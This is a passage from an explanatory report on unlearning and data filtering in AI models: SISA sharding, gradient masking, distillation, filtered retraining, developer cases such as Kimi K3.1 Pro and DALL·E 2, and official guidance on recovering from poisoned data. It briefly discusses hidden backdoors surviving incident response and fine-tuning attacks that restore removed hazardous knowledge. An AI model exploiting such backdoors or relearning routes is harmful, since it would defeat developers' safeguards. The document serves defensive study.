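The saving shrinks when the firm handles several deletions together, because they fall in different shards. For N documents, S shards and K random deletions, the expected number of documents to retrain on, ignoring slices, is

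N × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K

| Documents deleted together | SISA, 20 shards | Full retraining | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 499 | 9,999 | 20 times |
| 5 | 2,257 | 9,995 | 4.4 times |
| 20 | 6,395 | 9,980 | 1.6 times |
| 60 | 9,479 | 9,940 | 1.05 times |
| 300 | 9,700 | 9,700 | None |

The pesticide handbook spans 300 documents, so SISA with random shards would save the firm no retraining. If the firm had kept the whole handbook in one shard, it would need to retrain only that shard's model on its remaining 200 documents. Bourtoule and colleagues propose something similar for personal data, grouping the records of people who are likely to ask for deletion. Grouping data this way works only if the developer can guess what it will have to remove.

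SISA reduces accuracy because each model learns from only a fraction of the data. Bourtoule and colleagues measured the following with 20 shards of 50 slices each.

| Task | Deletions | Saving in time | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records, 2 classes | 8 | 4.63 times | Under 2 points |
| House numbers, 10 classes | 18 | 2.45 times | Under 2 points |
| ImageNet photographs, 1,000 classes | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points |

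The ImageNet figure is for top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if it is among the model's five best guesses. Each ImageNet shard has only about 64 examples per class, compared with over 6,000 for the shopping data. Averaging the models' confidence scores instead of counting votes recovered some of the lost accuracy. Starting each model from a network trained on public photographs helped more. With ten shards on CIFAR-100, it reduced the drop in accuracy to about 4 points, or under 1 point for top-5 accuracy. But SISA cannot remove anything the public network learned.

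The first two losses would fit within the garden firm's 3-point margin, but the third would not. The loss is also present from the start, even if nobody asks for a deletion. A large language model needs enormous amounts of text to perform well, so training 20 of them on a twentieth of the text each would probably reduce performance too much to be worthwhile.

### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

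Another way to prepare is to train a single model but reserve some of its parameters for the risky subject. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) call their method selective gradient masking in *Beyond Data Filtering*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. During training, text labelled as risky can update only the reserved parameters. For some harmless text, the developer switches off the reserved parameters so that the model learns to work without them. All other text trains the model normally. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

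Researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and used selective masking to remove its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. For comparison, they trained one model on data without the biology articles (the weak filter) and another on data that also left out medicine, chemistry and the environment (the strict filter). Selective masking removed more biology knowledge than either filter. It preserved more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter but less than the weak one. The masked model's general performance matched that of an ordinary model trained with about 5% less compute.

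The removal also lasted. The researchers retrained each model on biology text and counted the tokens it needed to match a model that had never lost its knowledge of biology.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective masking | 92 million |

The method tolerates labelling errors well, because unlabelled text on the risky subject mostly updates the reserved parameters anyway. In a smaller test, the researchers trained a model with 64 million parameters on English and Spanish, intending to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After removal, the model was no better at Spanish than an ordinary model trained on under 1 million tokens of Spanish.

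These models are thousands of times smaller than leading models and too small to give meaningful results on WMDP, so Shilov and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text instead of whether they could answer questions. If the method works at scale, the developer would get two models from one training run and could give the complete one to trusted researchers.

Moving knowledge after training is harder. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to move hazardous biology knowledge into removable "experts", the sub-networks that divide the work in some language models. With selective masking alone, the model still scored 68.4% on the WMDP biology benchmark after the experts were removed, because masking did not address the knowledge already in the rest of the model. Even the full method needed a clean-up step to lower the score by another 30.5 to 36.6 points.

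### Distilling the unlearned model into a fresh one

In distillation, a new model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) use an unlearned model as the teacher. The student starts from random parameters and trains only on the teacher's outputs, so it does not inherit knowledge that remains in the teacher's parameters but does not appear in those outputs.

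A model can retain knowledge even when its outputs closely match those of a model that never had it. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a small model that knew English and Korean to imitate a model that had seen only English. The two models' outputs became almost identical, yet the first relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A model that started from random parameters and was trained on the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

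A full distillation costs about as much as training a new model. To save compute, Lee and colleagues start from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

starting parameters = (1 − α) × unlearned + α × β × random noise

At α = 0, the student is the unlearned model. As α rises, less hidden knowledge survives, but the student needs more training to recover. At the strongest settings tested, the student resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and used 60% to 80% of the compute that retraining would take. The developer has to label only about 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

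The student also inherits the teacher's weaknesses. Lee and colleagues stopped training once the student reached 95% of the teacher's performance, so if the teacher had kept only 95% of the original model's performance, the student could end up with about 90%. On Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, their method made hazardous knowledge harder to restore but lowered MMLU scores by an average of 4.88%. They attribute the drop to too little training, since distillation used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. Distillation suits a developer who already plans to make a smaller, cheaper version of a model and can do the unlearning before distilling, but it is a poor remedy for version B, whose gardening ability is already damaged.

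### Full retraining on filtered data

Retraining produces a model that never learned the material, if the developer can find all of it. O'Brien and colleagues did this with language models of 6.9 billion parameters. Their first filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list typical of texts on biological threats. According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post, the list had about 6,000 terms and the collection had over 400 million documents. The strong version of the filtering removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in the final stage. The weak version did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage a small language model reviewed the flagged documents and removed only 4.96%. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

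The unfiltered model scored about 50% on WMDP's biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models on harder versions of the question set, which excluded questions that a model could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer separately. They scored above chance on ordinary multiple choice, and circuit breaking lowered that score further. The researchers saw no overall loss on tests of general knowledge and common sense. But they left virology out of both the general and the biology sections of MMLU, so these tests would not have shown a loss in virology like the one RMU caused.

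The filtered models are especially resistant to acquiring hazardous knowledge through further training. The Wikipedia training that undid circuit breaking left their scores on hazardous knowledge unchanged, and they also resisted 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. A developer can therefore adapt such a model for customers with much less risk that it will acquire this knowledge, though it can still use dangerous information included in its input.

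Anthropic's experiment had a more modest result. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch, described only as medium-sized, one with and one without text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A small language model scored each document for harm, and the researchers removed those above a threshold. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, while performance on MMLU, code and prose did not drop significantly. Measured by accuracy above chance, the filtered model had a third less hazardous knowledge. At 30.8%, it would narrowly exceed the garden firm's limit of 30%.

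### When retraining fails too

Filters miss some hazardous documents and discard some harmless ones. Shilov and colleagues point out that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, but that only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. In a collection of 100 million documents, 100,000 of them hazardous, the filter would miss 2,000 hazardous documents and discard about 125,000 harmless ones. Many of those harmless documents would be about ordinary biology, so the retrained model could fail the same boundary questions as an unlearned one.

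A filter's score on test documents is also a poor predictor of whether filtering will lower the hazardous score. The most accurate of Chen and colleagues' classifiers was a large model that followed written instructions. When they added it as a second check, filtering slightly raised the hazardous score. They suspect that the artificial documents used to rate the classifiers differed too much from real training data. Before starting the full run, a developer can test a filter with little compute by training two small models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data.

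*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) wastes less data by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. This method preserved more ability for the same reduction in unwanted knowledge, and worked better on larger models. But the largest model tested had only about 7 billion parameters, and the paper warns that a much more capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

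Discarding text can make a model worse even when the text looks worthless. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that, for language models trained with enough compute, using no quality filter can give the best results. This is a reason to keep filters for hazardous text narrow, but it doesn't justify leaving weapons research in the training data, because those filters serve a different purpose from quality filters.

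The garden firm's retrained chatbot failed both thresholds even though the firm had removed the handbook from the training data. For the chatbot to pass, the firm would have to filter the remaining documents as well and replace the lost gardening advice. Chance also affects how a training run turns out, so a developer who can afford only one may get a poor model.

### Repair or retrain

Suppose another attempt at repair would cost the firm $3,000, including both tests. Retraining on better-filtered documents would cost $40,000, and the firm assumes for now that the new model would pass. If a repair attempt has probability p of passing both tests, it saves an average of p × $40,000 in retraining costs, so it is worth making if p is above 3,000 ÷ 40,000, or 7.5%.

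It would be a mistake to assume that every attempt has the same chance. If two attempts have already failed, the banned chemistry and the gardening knowledge are probably hard to separate in this model. The firm's estimates might be:

| Attempt | Chance of passing, if earlier ones failed | Average saving | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | $16,000 | $3,000 | Try |
| 2 | 20% | $8,000 | $3,000 | Try |
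| 3 | 10% | $4,000 | $3,000 | Try |
| 4 | 5% | $2,000 | $3,000 | Retrain instead |

All three attempts fail with a probability of 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 43%. The expected cost of trying up to three times and then retraining is

$3,000 + 0.6 × $3,000 + 0.48 × $3,000 + 0.432 × $40,000 = $23,520

This is well below $40,000. If a retrained model had only an 80% chance of passing and the firm kept retraining until one passed, the average cost would be $50,000. The break-even chance of success for a repair would fall to 6%, but the fourth attempt would still not be worth making.

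However, a repaired model that passes is less safe than a retrained one, because later training could bring the removed knowledge back. Suppose there is a 20% chance that this happens after release and costs the firm and its customers $100,000. Each successful repair then saves an average of $20,000 instead of $40,000, and the third attempt is no longer worth its cost. If the harm would cost more than $162,500, even the first attempt loses money on average, and the firm should retrain at once.

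Each extra attempt also gives a bad model another chance to pass by luck. The firm should keep some questions of both kinds unused until it has a version it intends to release, and base the release decision on how that version answers them.

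## What developers and official guidance do in practice

Developers of large models seldom describe removing data after training in enough detail for outsiders to see the effect. In most public cases, they filtered the data before training. Filtering can also weaken a model's useful abilities. To measure that loss, a developer needs to compare the model with one that had the same starting point and the same training, except that no data was removed.

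### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and planned to publish its weights by early November. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot recall them or enforce safeguards on them. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot therefore removed cyber-related material from the training text and from the reinforcement learning tasks, which reward a model for succeeding, but kept general coding material.

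Moonshot noticed that the model got better at exploiting software flaws as its later training increased. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both, then compared the released model with a version trained with both left in. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model had chosen.

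Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives four scores from this test.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Further training raised the score by 57.2 points without the removal and by 47.7 points with it, so the removal prevented only about a sixth of the gain. This may be partly because the removal came late. The launch post on Kimi's website describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training, so the new model started with whatever hacking knowledge K3 already had. General coding practice probably also teaches much of what an attacker needs.

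Even the 9.5-point difference is uncertain, because the test may have been small. All four scores are possible with as few as 21 tasks, of which the models would have solved 7, 19, 17 and 18. On a test of that size, the model would have solved two fewer tasks after the removal. Even if the released model failed only those two and solved no new ones, the standard error would be 6.4 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The same scores on a test with ten times as many tasks could be enough to show a real difference.

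If the scores are accurate, an attacker could make up the difference by trying more often. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, the scores would imply a chance of about 54% per attempt without the removal and 43% with it. Five attempts with the released model would then be more likely to produce at least one success than three attempts with the model without the removal. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so extra attempts would help less than this.

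Moonshot said it wanted only to avoid releasing open weights that would extend the frontier of hacking ability, and it judged K3.1 Pro to be behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Outside testing broadly supports that judgment. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the model matched a closed Anthropic model from June 2026 on three simulated networks built for attack tests, a level no open-weight model had reached before. The removal may have kept K3.1 Pro behind the frontier, but the model was still very capable at hacking.

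#### What happened to ordinary coding

K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, according to Kimi's post, compared with 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks, it scored 61.2%, up from 55.95% for K3.

*中国最强开源模型杀到！Kimi K3.1 Pro剥离网络攻击数据* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 快科技, concludes from the first result that the removal hardly hurt general ability, but that does not follow. If the version without the removal had scored 70% on Terminal-Bench, the removal would have lowered the score by more than 4 points and the released model would still have beaten GPT-6 Astra. The improvement over K3 is no better evidence, because K3.1 Pro also had far more training, which could hide a loss.

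For a proper test, Moonshot could run the version without the removal, which it already had, on the same coding tests and publish both scores. It could also add boundary questions, such as asking both models to find and fix a flaw in a program, explain a security update, or write code that handles passwords safely. These questions matter because Moonshot defends open weights partly by arguing that they help organisations inspect and secure their own software. Finding a flaw to fix it takes much of the same skill as finding one to exploit, so the removal may have weakened that benefit.

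### gpt-oss

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, are a similar case with less evidence. According to their model card, OpenAI filtered the pre-training data for harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge, by reusing filters it had built for GPT-4o. OpenAI did this before any training, earlier than Moonshot applied its filtering.

The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 90.0% on MMLU at its highest reasoning setting, while OpenAI's closed o4-mini scored 93.0%. The 90.0% score shows that the filtered model has broad general knowledge. But the 3-point difference doesn't measure how much filtering reduced performance, since the two models also differ in size, training data and training method. OpenAI published no matched pair of models like those in the controlled filtering experiments.

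To test how much biological ability an attacker could add, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b for dangerous biology and found that the result still fell short of OpenAI's threshold for high capability. This is useful evidence about whether the release was safe, but the test did not measure whether the filters also removed harmless virology, the area where RMU did the most damage to Zephyr-7B.

### Two image generators

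OpenAI removed violent and sexual pictures from the training data of DALL·E 2, an image generator. In *DALL·E 2 Pre-Training Mitigations* (2022), the company explained that it chose to remove too much rather than too little because it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget.

OpenAI compared models trained with and without the filtering. For the prompt "a CEO", the unfiltered model generated more men than women, and the filtered model generated almost only men. The imbalance grew because filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. This was probably because the filters flagged pictures of women as sexual more often.

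OpenAI corrected this without restoring the deleted pictures. It trained a classifier to distinguish the filtered collection from the unfiltered one, then gave more weight in training to the remaining pictures that resembled those the filter tended to remove. After this, the frequencies of both words were within about 1% of their original values.

DALL·E 2 is the most informative of these cases because OpenAI had a matched comparison and looked at what the pictures showed. The filtered model would probably have passed a test of picture quality, because such a test doesn't check whether the CEOs it draws are all men. The garden firm could have the same problem if filtering removed most documents about one climate. Its chatbot might still give correct advice but assume that no customer lives in that climate.

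Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, had more visible problems. The company used a classifier to estimate the probability that each training picture was sexual, and removed every picture rated above 0.1. If the estimates were accurate, a picture rated 0.15 had an 85% chance of not being sexual, but was still removed. Stability AI later acknowledged that the filter had greatly reduced the number of people in the training data. Users complained that the model drew people badly.

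Stability AI released version 2.1 two weeks later. It had trained version 2.0 for another 55,000 steps with the old filter threshold, then for 155,000 steps with a threshold of 0.98, which let many more pictures through. This was a form of repair training, except that the developer deliberately brought back some of the data it had removed. By relaxing the filter, it also accepted a greater risk of letting in sexual pictures.

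Comparing these two versions cannot establish how much of the damage the filter caused. Version 2.0 also replaced the component that interprets the user's prompt, which could explain some of the complaints, especially those about artists' styles that the model no longer recognised. Version 2.1 had a looser filter and 210,000 more training steps. Its improvement is consistent with Stability AI's explanation, but the extra training might have produced part of it.

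| Model | Removed before or during training | Matched comparison | Known effect on wanted ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyber material in later training | For hacking only | Unknown |
| gpt-oss | Hazardous material, especially biology | None published | Unknown |
| DALL·E 2 | Violent and sexual pictures | Yes | Fewer women in some pictures, then corrected |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Pictures rated above 0.1 for sexual content | None published | Worse pictures of people, improved in 2.1 |

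### Guidance on recovering from bad data

Official guidance could make such comparisons routine by requiring them, but most of it covers security in general and leaves testing to the developer.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is writing a voluntary guide to cybersecurity for AI. The preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, December 2025), gives separate advice on protecting AI systems, using AI in cyber defence and resisting attacks that use AI.

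For AI used in defence, the draft says that recovery after an incident "may include retraining or disabling AI modules", and advises organisations to define in advance what triggers a rollback. A trigger could be the detection rate falling below a fixed level, but the organisation chooses both the measure and the level. The matching entry on protecting AI systems in general, which would cover the garden firm's chatbot, says only that standard cybersecurity practices apply. Standard practice for ordinary software is to restore a clean backup, which works for a poisoned model only if the organisation knows which saved copy was made before the poisoning.

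Megas and colleagues advise organisations to record which version of a dataset they used to train a model, when they trained it and with what settings. With these records, a developer who finds a bad document can identify every model trained on it and the last checkpoint saved before it was used. Without them, the developer may have to retrain from the start, even if the document was used only late in training.

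The advice may change. NIST took comments until the end of January 2026 and held a workshop that month. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) describes the workshop as input for the next draft. NIST's April slides, *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), still show the initial public draft as upcoming and list the meaning of "standard cybersecurity practices apply" as a topic for discussion. NIST planned to release that draft in 2026, but the December 2025 version appears to be the latest available.

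The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project, is more specific about the order of work. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) covers attacks of many kinds, including poisoned training data. Applied to poison, its steps are roughly these:

1. Copy the affected model's weights as evidence, then switch users to a safe earlier version.
2. Remove the poisoned data, and roll the model back or retrain it from a trusted baseline.
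3. Try to reproduce the attack on the new model.
4. Run tests of robustness and bias, and check the model against thresholds for performance and fairness.
5. Return it to service in stages, with closer monitoring than usual.

This comes close to the two tests that an unlearned model needs. Before full release, step 3 checks whether the poison still works and step 4 checks retained performance. But the framework doesn't specify a test set for step 4 or a figure for either threshold. The garden firm could comply by requiring 60% on gardening, and version B would pass with 71%.

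Step 3 also works only if the developer knows about the attack, so a hidden backdoor could survive every step. In that case, retraining from a baseline the attacker could not have reached is safer than repairing the model.

Governments have given more attention to keeping bad data out. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published *AI Data Security* with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance recommends tracking where data came from, signing it digitally and checking that it has not changed. One way to check for changes is to store a checksum, a short code calculated from a file, and recalculate it later. The new code will almost certainly differ if anyone has altered the file.

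A developer can use the same precautions to protect known-good data and saved models. If the firm stores a checksum for its 2,000 gardening questions, it can later confirm that nobody has edited the official answers, but a checksum cannot show that those answers were right. The guidance also recommends monitoring a model for data drift, a gradual change in the inputs it receives, and retraining it on newer data when needed. It does not specify how far performance may fall before retraining is necessary.

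### Acceptance criteria for medical models

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) goes furthest in setting the required performance in advance. A manufacturer that changes an authorised medical device may need a new authorisation if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For software that uses AI, this could mean a new application for each major retraining. Since a 2022 change in the law, the manufacturer can instead ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, then make the changes it describes without applying again.

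The FDA's guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the changes the manufacturer expects to make.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes the acceptance criteria.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, alone and together.

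The manufacturer proposes the figures and the FDA reviews them before any change takes place. The test data should be separate from the training data and represent the patients doctors will use the device on, including relevant subgroups. If a modified model misses the criteria, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the change.

Suppose a company sells software that finds lung tumours in scans, and a hospital withdraws permission for 5,000 scans used in training. The company's approved plan allows retraining on a changed dataset if the new model finds at least 90% of tumours overall and at least 85% in each age group. The retrained model finds 92% overall but only 78% in patients under 40, because many of the withdrawn scans came from a clinic for younger adults. The company cannot release this model under the plan, even though it meets the overall minimum. It has to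 find more scans of younger patients or submit a new application.

In this example, the criteria protect an ability that removing the scans damaged, although the FDA wrote its guidance mainly for planned improvements. The criteria would not show whether the 5,000 scans still influence the model, so the company would need to test for that separately.

The FDA's guidance is not legally binding, but a manufacturer with an approved plan can use that plan only for changes that follow it. The plan's acceptance criteria therefore have more force than thresholds that a developer sets for itself and can change without telling anyone.

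### What each document demands

| Document | Numerical pass mark | Test data | Retraining | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST draft profile | Organisation defines rollback triggers | Organisation's choice | One option for recovery | Roll back when a trigger is met |
| CoSAI framework | Organisation sets thresholds | Robustness and bias tests, unnamed | From a trusted baseline, or recreate the model | Not ready for full service |
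| Joint data security guidance | None | None named | Recommended when data drift | Not specified |
| FDA guidance on change plans | Manufacturer proposes, FDA reviews | Separate and representative, described in the plan | Only if the plan includes it | Do not release the change |

None of the four sets a universal figure, names a public test that every model must take, or requires full retraining after bad data turns up. There is good reason to leave out a universal figure, since a loss of 3 points might be harmless in a gardening chatbot but dangerous in software that reads scans. A published figure can also become a target, as the MMLU threshold in the SemEval competition seems to have done.

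However, guidance can require a good procedure without deciding how much loss is acceptable. It could require a developer to write down the pass mark before the removal, test the original and changed models on the same questions, and report the margin of error. The FDA's approach already includes the first step, with an outside reviewer who can object to a lenient mark. NIST and CoSAI could ask for all three, and users could then judge whether a developer's mark was strict enough.

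The FDA's approach would be hard to copy in full for a general language model. A tumour detector has one task and a known group of patients, so a reviewer can tell whether the test covers its use. People use a chatbot for thousands of tasks, many of which the developer did not foresee, and no plan could set a minimum level of performance for each. A developer could still set criteria for the abilities most at risk from a particular removal. For Moonshot, those abilities would have been ordinary coding and defensive security work, measured against the version of its model it had already trained without the removal.
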